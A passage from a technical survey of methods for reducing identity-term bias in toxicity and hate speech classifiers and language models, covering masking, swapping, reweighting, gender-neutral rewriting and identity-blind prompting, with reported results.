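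Pretraining adds a further complication, because the model has learned about the names before anyone masks them. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, reset most of BERT and repeated its pretraining on a small set of tweets. During this stage the model learns to guess hidden words from their context. Replacing group names with an "unknown" token throughout the stage lowered the later false positive rate on tweets naming minority groups from 25.1% to 21.7%, with F1 falling from 78.5 to 77.8. Keeping the names visible throughout, so that the model never had to guess them, raised the rate to 32.5%. Learning to predict a group name from its context therefore seems to make a model depend less on the name itself.

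### What goes wrong with swapping

Masking hides which group a comment names, whereas swapping tries to make that information useless by showing the classifier each comment with several group names. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments about Muslims are toxic, but only 5 of 100 about Buddhists. Adding a swapped copy of every comment gives each group 200 comments, of which 65 (32.5%) are toxic. The two names are now equally associated with toxicity, but if only 10% of all comments are toxic, either name is still evidence of toxicity, just as a merged category would be.

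Substitution in place keeps the dataset at its original size, so training takes less compute and comparisons are fairer. But it can reverse the bias instead of removing it. If the program swaps the group names in every comment in the example, rather than adding swapped copies, "Buddhist" ends up with the 60% and "Muslim" with the 5%. Swapping the names in a random half of each group's comments avoids this.

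Many identity swaps produce nonsense. Zhang and colleagues give "He gives birth" as an example, and add that swapping becomes impractical with dozens of groups. On a collection of sexist and ordinary tweets, 2,723 swapped examples cut their classifier's false positive equality difference from 0.147 to 0.047. AUC on template sentences, which measures how well the classifier separates sexist templates from harmless ones, fell from 0.673 to 0.651, but the drop was not statistically significant.

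Swapping group names can also make the label wrong. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give the example of an insulting post demanding that Mexicans go back to their countries. The post is still hate speech if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but not if it is replaced with "women", and augmentation would label both versions hateful. Most asymmetric pairs are less absurd, which makes them harder to catch.

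Word lists can leave out some groups. Wadhwa and colleagues tried to extend the list automatically, starting from ten pairs such as "man" and "woman". Their program finds similar words for each member of a pair, forms new pairs, and keeps those whose members have enough neighbouring words in common. It found "father" and "mother", but also "black" and "american", "trump" and "obama", and "boy" and "person". Replacing "boy" with "person" is an unintended case of term generalisation.

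The longer list lowered the counterfactual gap on Wikipedia comments from 0.0057 to 0.0008 with pairing and from 0.0086 to 0.0045 with augmentation. However, the test swaps came from the same list, so the improvement shows that training on more names helps with those names but doesn't show whether it helps with groups still missing from the list.

Combining methods can cancel their effects. As Fillies and colleagues point out, swapping gendered words and then replacing them all with one token turns every swapped copy into a duplicate of the original. Term generalisation would likewise create duplicates if "Muslim" were swapped with "Sikh" and both were then replaced with "member of a religious group". The duplicates add no variety, but they make comments that name a group count twice.

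### Restricting swaps to plausible ones

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues addressed the label problem by asking a language model, GPT-2, which swaps make sense. GPT-2 estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. Adding the logarithms gives a score for the whole sentence:

log *P*(*x*) = Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier words)

The program replaces the group name in a post with each of the other names on a list of 77 terms for social groups, and keeps a swapped version only if it is at least as probable as the original. To use invented scores, if the original post about Mexicans scored −41, a version with "Hispanics" at −40 would pass and one with "women" at −47 would not. Training then pairs the classifier's outputs for the original and only those versions that pass. A stereotype closely associated with one group should have few plausible swaps, so the classifier can keep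 treating it as specific to that group.

The paper compares several ways of choosing the pairs. The gap here uses logits and interchangeable template sentences, so it isn't comparable with the earlier gaps:

| Training | F1, Gab | Gap, Gab | F1, forum | Gap, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.3 | 1.99 | 78.5 | 1.16 |
| Pairing, all swaps of non-hateful posts | 70.0 | 1.98 | 77.6 | 0.98 |
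| Pairing, swaps within one category, such as race | 62.1 | 2.24 | 80.3 | 1.06 |
| Pairing, random words instead of group names | 66.5 | 1.24 | 80.6 | 0.99 |
| Pairing, plausible swaps only | 73.3 | 0.87 | 82.0 | 0.53 |

Plausible swaps give the smallest gap and the highest F1 on both datasets, although the advantage in F1 on Gab is only 0.01. Pairing each forum post with a version containing a random, irrelevant word also improved F1 by two points and reduced the gap, so part of the benefit on the forum doesn't come from choosing sensible groups. Keeping swaps within one category reduced F1 on Gab by 11 points. The reason is unclear, since these swaps should be more sensible than random ones.

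The filter also measures plausibility only roughly. Given two possible swaps, the annotators, who were the paper's own authors, chose the same one as GPT-2 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A sentence's probability also depends on how common the group name is. An ordinary sentence about a bakery may fail the filter with "Sikh" in it because the word was rare in GPT-2's training data, so smaller groups would get less protection.

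The program deliberately relies on GPT-2's stereotypes to help it recognise stereotyped posts. But *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020), an earlier version of the work, notes that stereotyped content isn't always hateful. A harmless post about a Muslim fasting may have few plausible swaps for the group name, in which case training doesn't push the classifier to treat the post fairly.

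### Rewriting the words around the name

Swapping one word often leaves the rest of the sentence inconsistent. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) used 98,583 rewrites by people to train a language model, the perturber, to rewrite the whole passage. The perturber takes a text, a word to change and a target group. Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022) gives the example "He likes his grandma", which becomes "She likes her grandma" or "They like their grandma". The grandmother stays a woman because the word to change refers to the grandchild.

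In a longer example, the perturber turns a passage about Queen Victoria into one about King Victor. It changes the name, title and pronouns throughout but keeps the word "mother" in "his mother", which a program that swapped every gendered word would have changed to "father". The perturber still makes mistakes, such as "A Asian Austin Powers", and the passage about King Victor is no longer true. The false content matters little for a toxicity classifier, but it would matter a great deal if the text were also used to teach a model history.

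Qian and colleagues substitute the rewritten text in place and keep the original label. They also define a "fairscore", the share of a classifier's decisions that change when the perturber rewrites the input, so a lower score is better. Models trained on rewritten text were usually fairer by this measure without performing worse, but the classification tests came from GLUE, a general collection of language tasks in which the group rarely matters. In hate speech detection, rewriting an asymmetric sentence can make its original label wrong, and a more fluent rewrite doesn't make this less likely.

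The perturber covers gender, race or ethnicity, and age, but not religion, so it was not trained to turn the Muslim baker into a Sikh one. It also leaves words such as "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged, because they are only statistically associated with a gender. A rewriter for religion that followed the same rule would presumably leave "mosque" unchanged, so the training data would include a sentence about a Buddhist on the way home from the mosque.

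### Changing how much each comment counts

Sample-oriented methods avoid strange sentences because they don't write any. Zhang and colleagues give every training comment a weight:

*w* = *Q*(*y*) / *P*(*y* | *z*)

Each comment is weighted by *Q*(*y*) / *P*(*y* | *z*), where *Q*(*y*) is the share of all comments with the label *y* and *P*(*y* | *z*) is the share with that label among comments naming the same group. In the Wikipedia data, 9.6% of all comments and 57.4% of those containing "gay" are toxic, so a toxic comment containing "gay" gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.574, or 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904 / 0.426, or 2.1. The 498 toxic comments containing "gay" then count as about 83 and the 370 harmless ones as about 785, which lowers their toxic share to 9.6%. If 60% of comments containing "Muslim" and 10% of all comments were toxic, the harmless comment about the bakery would count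 2.25 times.

This goes further than swapping because it brings each name to the overall rate, not just to the average for all groups. Zhang and colleagues estimate the shares with a separate classifier, and on the two larger datasets they also account for comment length.

| Data | Correction | AUC, original test | False positive equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | None | 0.960 | 7.41 |
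| Wikipedia | Added neutral examples | 0.959 | 5.29 |
| Wikipedia | Reweighting | 0.956 | 4.80 |
| CivilComments | None | 0.928 | 3.09 |
| CivilComments | Added neutral examples | 0.928 | 0.18 |
| CivilComments | Reweighting | 0.922 | 0.09 |

Reweighting does about as well as adding neutral examples, with a slightly lower AUC, and doesn't require finding or labeling new comments. But the weights must depend on the label. Liu and Avci also tried giving every comment that names a group ten times the usual weight, whether or not it was toxic. This did not change the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic, and the word's average attribution rose from 0.272 to 0.353.

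Reweighting assumes that, without prejudice in the data, comments about every group would be toxic equally often. It also assumes that the available harmless comments about a group are typical of the missing ones. If a collection has ten comments about Sikhs and only one is harmless, that one gets a weight of about nine, and the classifier may learn that comment's peculiarities. If all ten are toxic, there are no harmless comments to give more weight.

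When annotators have mislabelled the comments, changing the labels may be more direct. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) translated tweets with features of African American English into a dialect closer to that of white Americans. If a classifier rated the translation as harmless, they changed the original's label from toxic to harmless. This reduced dialect bias more than the model corrections they tested. The same approach might catch mislabelled comments about a group, but swapping the group's name would bring back the problem of asymmetric pairs.

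### Results on newer models

The most useful recent comparison is by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They tested six corrections on BERT and RoBERTa, and several prompts on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. No correction reduced bias on every measure. The results for BERT with counterfactual data augmentation on CivilComments show why a single measure can mislead. Each cell gives the figure before and after the correction, in percentage points:

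| Identity axis | Accuracy | Score change when the group changes | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 78.4 → 76.8 | 3.17 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 5.88 | 10.0 → 18.5 |
| Gender | 88.1 → 86.7 | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 2.00 | 12.0 → 7.6 |
| Religion | 85.9 → 84.8 | 1.27 → 0.90 | 5.77 → 5.67 | 30.9 → 24.1 |

For race, augmentation made scores depend much less on the name, but it also made the error rates for Black and white people less equal. In the uncorrected classifier, the effect of the names may have partly offset the effect of the surrounding words, in which case removing only the effect of the names would widen the gap in error rates. Term generalisation carries the same risk.

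Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues also retested attribution penalties with several ways of measuring a word's influence. The penalties consistently reduced differences in false negative rates, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. But the researchers chose the penalty's strength separately for each measure of bias, so a developer who has to settle on one classifier should expect smaller improvements. Penalizing one kind of attribution can also make that kind less able to detect the model's bias. After the researchers trained BERT with penalties on its attention, the weights it gives to words, attention-based explanations became much worse at identifying biased decisions, but measuring how the score changes when the group name is removed still identified them.

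Instructing the language models to be fair reduced some differences and increased others. With Qwen3-4B, the difference in false positive rates between religions fell from 21.1 to 4.7 points, while the difference in accuracy rose from 17.4 to 19.3.

The comparison includes neither masking nor term generalisation, and no published study appears to have tested term generalisation against pairing, reweighting and attribution penalties on the same data. A developer choosing between them has to go by what each method does to the training data and the classifier:

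| Method | What it equalises | What it discards | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term generalisation | Scores for names that share a replacement | Which of those groups the comment names | A word list, a hierarchy and a program to rewrite every comment | Abuse that depends on the group; clues in other words; poor replacements |
| Masking | Scores for all listed names | The group and the identity axis | A word list and a program to rewrite every comment | Abuse that depends on the group or axis; a token that itself becomes a sign of abuse |
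| Counterfactual data augmentation | Toxic shares of the swapped names | Nothing from the original data | Interchangeable names and longer training | Nonsense sentences; wrong labels; scores that stay unequal |
| Substitution in place | Toxic shares, if the program swaps the right proportion | The original version of each swapped comment | Interchangeable names or a trained rewriter | Nonsense and wrong labels; a reversed bias if every comment changes |
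| Paired-output training | Scores for listed names, approximately | Most distinctions between the names, even in toxic comments | Interchangeable names and control of training | Asymmetric pairs; most unlisted names |
| Pairing with plausible swaps | Scores where a language model accepts the swap | Fewer distinctions in stereotyped comments | The same, plus a language model | Rare names; harmless comments that fit a stereotype |
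| Added neutral examples | Toxic shares across names | Nothing | New harmless comments for each name | Groups for which such comments are scarce |
| Reweighting | Each name's toxic share and the overall share | Much of the influence of toxic comments about heavily abused groups | A word list or group labels, and control of training | Groups with few or no harmless comments |
| Attribution penalty | The influence of listed names, at close to zero | The name's own contribution, including as an insult | A word list, control of training and more computing time | Names used as insults; bias hidden from the chosen attribution method |
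| Adversarial correction | How poorly a second classifier can detect each group | Some of what reveals the group, including context | Group labels and control of training | Information that a new classifier can still recover |

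## Broader terms in language models

Developers increasingly detect hateful comments by prompting a large language model rather than training a classifier. They then have no labelled training text to rewrite, so they can apply term generalisation only to the comment in the prompt.

Wang and Song measured how much the group name affects the output of language models. In September 2026, they gave four current models 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. Each template came in seven versions, one for each group: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

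To find out whether a model does worse on one group, Wang and Song calculated its excess error:

Δ(*g*) = (1/|*T*|) × Σ [*e*(*t*, *g*) − (1/6) × Σ *e*(*t*, *h*)]

Here *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the model misclassifies the version of template *t* that names group *g*, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the other six groups *h*, and the outer sum covers all templates in the set *T*. If a model misclassifies the version about women but classifies the other six correctly, the template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it also misclassifies the version about immigrants, the template adds only 5/6.

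The next table gives the results. Excess error is for hateful sentences about women and is in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones, across all of HateCheck.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the verdict depends on the group | Excess error, women | The same, with a definition in the prompt |
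|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | – |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.8%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as harmless, explaining that the sentence expressed personal dislike of one individual. When "trans people" replaced "women", it classified the sentence as hate speech against a group. The reason a model gives may not be what caused its verdict, but Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women and got right for other groups.

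The last column gives the results when the prompt included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Neither of the two larger gaps changed by a statistically significant amount. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess error for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

### What a broader term might do to a verdict

No published test appears to have replaced the names in these templates with broader terms, so the likely effects have to be inferred. If all seven names became "people", the seven versions would be identical and the excess error would be zero for every group. But "I really can't stand people like you" names no protected group, and it sounds even more like a private quarrel than the sentence about women. A model would probably classify it as harmless, and so treat the groups equally by missing the abuse of all of them.

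Models might still classify crude abuse, such as a threat, as hateful when its target is just "people". All four models misjudged the same 26 HateCheck sentences. They classified 24 of these as hateful, including "You are human garbage," even though the sentences attack an individual or a target that the definition doesn't protect. Classifying such abuse as hateful is good enough for a site that removes all abuse, but not for one that has to count hate speech separately.

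Replacing the names with "members of a protected group" should have the opposite effect, because it states that the group is protected, which the models' explanations often mention when the verdict is right. But the developer would have to decide in advance whether immigrants, for example, are a protected group, and the model would no longer make that part of the judgment. The phrase is also rare outside laws and policies, so it might lead a model to treat a harmless comment as one about discrimination. "People of a particular gender" avoids the legal term, but the models may still treat the abuse as personal, as they do with abuse of women.

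### Rewriting gender out of a sentence

Gender-neutral writing is the most familiar form of term generalisation. It turns "chairman" into "chair" and "she" into "they". A list of word pairs covers most nouns, but the right replacement for a pronoun can depend on grammar. "Her" becomes "their" in "This is her pen" and "them" in "This pen belongs to her". Verbs may also have to change.

Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, started with 15 million Wikipedia sentences that contain masculine or feminine pronouns, but not both. Their program replaces these pronouns with forms of "they", using a parser to find the verbs that go with "he" or "she", and GPT-2 to choose the more probable of "their" and "them". They then trained a neural network on the program's output to do the whole rewrite in one step. Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, took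 a similar approach with 2.3 million Reddit sentences, and used a grammar checker to correct the verbs.

Both groups compared the output with neutral versions that people had written or checked. The word error rate is the number of words one would have to change, add or delete to get the correct version, divided by that version's length:

| Test sentences | Left unchanged | Rules | Neural network |
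|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, five sources | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues, artificial | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues, subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues, Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

In the second experiment, Sun and colleagues' network did better than the rules it had learned from. The rules turned "He's worked" into "They are worked", a kind of mistake the network mostly avoided. Both made more mistakes on feminine sentences than on masculine ones, partly because the rules had trouble with "her".

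### What a neutral pronoun hides

A rewritten sentence can have a low word error rate without keeping the original meaning. "He hit her because she left" becomes "They hit them because they left", which could match the correct neutral version word for word, but readers can't tell from it who hit whom. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their method to sentences about one person. Vanmassenhove and colleagues' program accepts sentences about several people but can't rewrite the pronouns for only one of them.

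A language model can also introduce a new error when it substitutes broader terms. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023), GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes wrote "themselves" instead of "them" when rewriting sentences. "She saw her play" then becomes "They saw themselves play", which is about one person instead of two.

Other languages make the task harder because gender affects more than nouns and pronouns. The Spanish sentence "Está cansada" ("She is tired") has no noun or pronoun, but the adjective is feminine, and for a man it would be "cansado". A program therefore has to find and rewrite adjectives too. Replacing a man's name with "la persona" ("the person") doesn't make a sentence neutral, because "persona" is grammatically feminine and its adjectives must match. Vanmassenhove and colleagues note that few languages have settled on neutral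 pronouns and word endings.

"They" is also the pronoun that some non-binary people have chosen. If a program uses it for everyone, it no longer indicates that choice, and a trans woman who calls herself "she" loses a pronoun that may matter a great deal to her. Sun and colleagues want their method to help people choose how software refers to them, and warn against using it to guess anyone's pronouns. A hate speech classifier doesn't display the rewritten text, so the main harm there would be missed abuse, such as when someone repeatedly calls a trans woman "he" to insult her and the program changes it to "they".

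### Neutral words in abuse classifiers

The closest test of replacing "woman" with "person" in abuse detection used small neural networks rather than language models. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) ran the NeuTral Rewriter on three collections of tweets. They rewrote only 60% of the tweets it could change, so that the networks would still learn the gendered words. They then tested the networks on 3,006 template sentences, divided equally among those with female terms, male terms and neutral terms such as "person", "sibling" and "they".

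The table gives two AUCs for the two collections where the groups differed clearly. The first falls when harmless sentences with these terms score too high, and the second falls when abusive ones score too low.

| Training tweets | Terms | AUC, harmless sentences with the terms against other abusive ones | AUC, abusive sentences with the terms against other harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist, sexist and neutral | Female | 0.58 | 0.87 |
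| | Male | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| | Neutral | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Hateful, offensive and neutral | Female | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| | Male | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| | Neutral | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The networks treated neutral terms much like male ones. This might be partly because words for people in general often have masculine associations, although "person" itself was almost neutral in the embeddings that Sobhani and colleagues examined. If a developer replaced "woman" with "person" in new comments, these networks would probably flag fewer harmless comments about women but miss more of the abusive ones.

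Sobhani and colleagues' networks flagged sentences about women too readily, whereas Hy4 and DeepSeek don't flag them readily enough. A developer therefore can't assume that a neutral word will correct an error in the same direction in both kinds of system. Sobhani and colleagues also kept the original labels on their rewritten tweets without checking them, so some of the labels may be wrong.

### Training a language model on neutral text

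Neutral wording can also go into a language model's training text. In *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) searched a large collection of web text for words such as "spokesman", "showgirl" and "man-crush", and paired each with a neutral alternative, producing 692 pairs, including plurals. Only about a fifth of the gendered forms they found were feminine.

They used this list and an earlier one to rewrite about 514,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) of news, web pages and Wikipedia. A second version of the text also had neutral pronouns. They then gave three small language models one or three rounds of further training on either version, which makes four trained versions of each model. The table compares the original models with the range for those four:

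| Measure | Ideal | GPT-2 | PHI-1.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (CrowS-Pairs) | 50% | 56.9% → 54.2–55.0% | 55.7% → 50.8–51.9% | 60.2% → 49.0–56.3% |
| Gender stereotypes from Reddit (*t* statistic) | near 0 | −1.28 → −2.01 to −0.77 | −1.83 → −2.72 to −2.06 | −0.50 → −2.62 to 0.22 |
| Hurtful completions about women and men | 0 | 0.140 → 0.101–0.124 | 0.079 → 0.084–0.123 | 0.035 → 0.012–0.044 |

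CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in the group they name. The score measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no overall preference. All 12 trained versions moved closer to 50%. On the Reddit sentences, where a negative score means that the model favours the stereotype, ten of the 12 shifted further towards the stereotype. Half the versions produced fewer hurtful completions than the original model, and the other half produced more.

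Bartl and Leavy conclude that the training reduces stereotyping overall, but that conclusion depends heavily on which measure one trusts. CrowS-Pairs has only 262 gender pairs, so GPT-2's improvement comes from a net change in five to seven of them. RoBERTa's best result, a change in about 29 pairs, is stronger evidence. The experiment also lacks a model trained for just as long on the same text without the replacements, so some of the changes, good and bad, may come from the extra training.

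The program left names alone but otherwise replaced words without considering the context. For example, it changed "He told newsmen at the scene" to "They told reporters at the scene". "They" could mean one person or several, so a model trained on many such sentences may get worse at keeping track of who is who. Bartl and Leavy leave the effect on general language ability to later work.

### Replacing a name with a list of alternatives

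A language model may know so much about a name that it ignores the sentence. Given "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", GPT-3.5 described the relation between the two as "founder" when the right choice was "visitor". Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, corrected this through the prompt:

1. Replace each name with a placeholder, such as "subject_entity".
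2. Ask the model for two similar names.
3. Define the placeholder with all three names in random order, as in "Assume subject_entity can be any of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos, and Steve Jobs".
4. Put this definition before the rewritten text and ask the question.

The list of names that defines each placeholder serves as a broader term. It conveys roughly "the head of a technology company" without anyone having to look up that category in a hierarchy. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested this on sentences that contradict what GPT-3.5 had memorised about the names. With the lists, the model's F1 for identifying relations was 71.8. Without them, it stopped giving memorised answers altogether, but F1 fell to 37.9 because the bare placeholder had removed useful information along with the bias. The model gave memorised answers more often when Bill Gates and Microsoft held the same position in their lists,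 apparently because it could match them up.

For models they could retrain, Wang, Mo and colleagues used a method close to the averaged embeddings of Badjatiya and colleagues. During training, they replaced each part of a name with a random point among the embeddings of its neighbours, and afterwards with the central point. They compared this with masking and with random names of the same type, using F1 for RoBERTa:

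| Correction | Ordinary test | Test with changed names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Masking | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 |
| Points among similar names | 70.8 | 68.0 |

Masking made the two results nearly equal, mostly by lowering accuracy on the ordinary test. Using the neighbouring points kept almost all of that accuracy and improved the other result by 5.7 points.

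The prompt method would be easy to adapt to hate speech, for example with "Assume GROUP can be any of Muslims, Sikhs and Christians". This would keep the identity axis (religion) but hide the specific religion. However, these experiments cover people, companies and places, not social groups.

### Identity details in prompts

Language models also make or support decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can disregard race and gender in a prompt when told to. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, each with eight versions for the combinations of two genders and four races, plus a neutral version that used "they" and did not mention race.

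They measured the logarithm of the odds that the model would answer "yes" rather than "no". The table shows how far this was, on average, from the same model's result for the neutral version:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would decide without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
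| Given the original, then the neutral version to judge alone | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A difference of 1.34 changes the odds by a factor of nearly four. Every instruction increased the distance from the neutral result, although the instructions partly reduced the systematic preference for particular groups. In the last row, which is the most relevant to term generalisation, the model had a suitable neutral text, but the original was still in the conversation and continued to affect the answer.

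Christian and Mazor sent only the neutral version to a fresh copy of the model, which never saw the original, and gave its answer to the first copy, which usually adopted it. This brought the answers closer to the neutral result than any instruction did, and no significant preference for a race or gender remained. The models did less well when they had to prepare the neutral text themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of those requests still contained gendered pronouns.

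A developer could send only the neutral version, and the eight applicants must then get the same answer. Christian and Mazor treat that answer as the fair one by definition. Their results therefore show how to get a decision that doesn't depend on race or gender, but not whether the decision is good.

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to check whether the answer to a question depends on each identity detail in it. If the answer would be the same without a detail, the program deletes the detail or replaces it with a neutral word such as "individual". Otherwise the detail stays.

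They tested this on prompts in which users described themselves with one of 18 identities, such as "Muslim", "woman" or "unemployed", before asking an unrelated question. For each identity *i*, they took the model's score *s*ᵢ on a set of questions and measured how far these scores lay from their average *s̄*:

personalization bias = (1/18) × Σ |*s*ᵢ − *s̄*|

Across three models, the program reduced this figure by 57% to 89%, depending on the set of questions. Instructing the models not to use the person's identity was much less reliable and increased the figure by 32% on harmful requests. With Llama 3.3, the scores after rewriting were within 0.003 of those for prompts that never mentioned an identity. The problem was usually small before rewriting, with an average distance below one percentage point in ten of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Most of the 89% reduction came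 from one model, gpt-oss-20B, whose figure fell from 4.48 to 0.25.

People agreed with 98.8% of 500 rewritten questions. One of the errors replaced "woman" with "person" in a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, which removed the point of the question. In hate speech detection, where the group matters more often, a cautious check would keep most group names and the bias attached to them.

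Résumés can still reveal a candidate's ethnicity and gender after the names are removed. A filter in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) caught every Japanese candidate's name, but other details can also identify a group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants without names, covering four ethnicities and two genders. Models could infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Tan and colleagues found that these clues can affect hiring decisions, and that asking a model to explain itself may amplify the bias. A program could replace "Tamil" with "a second language", but an employer who needs a Tamil speaker could not then find one.
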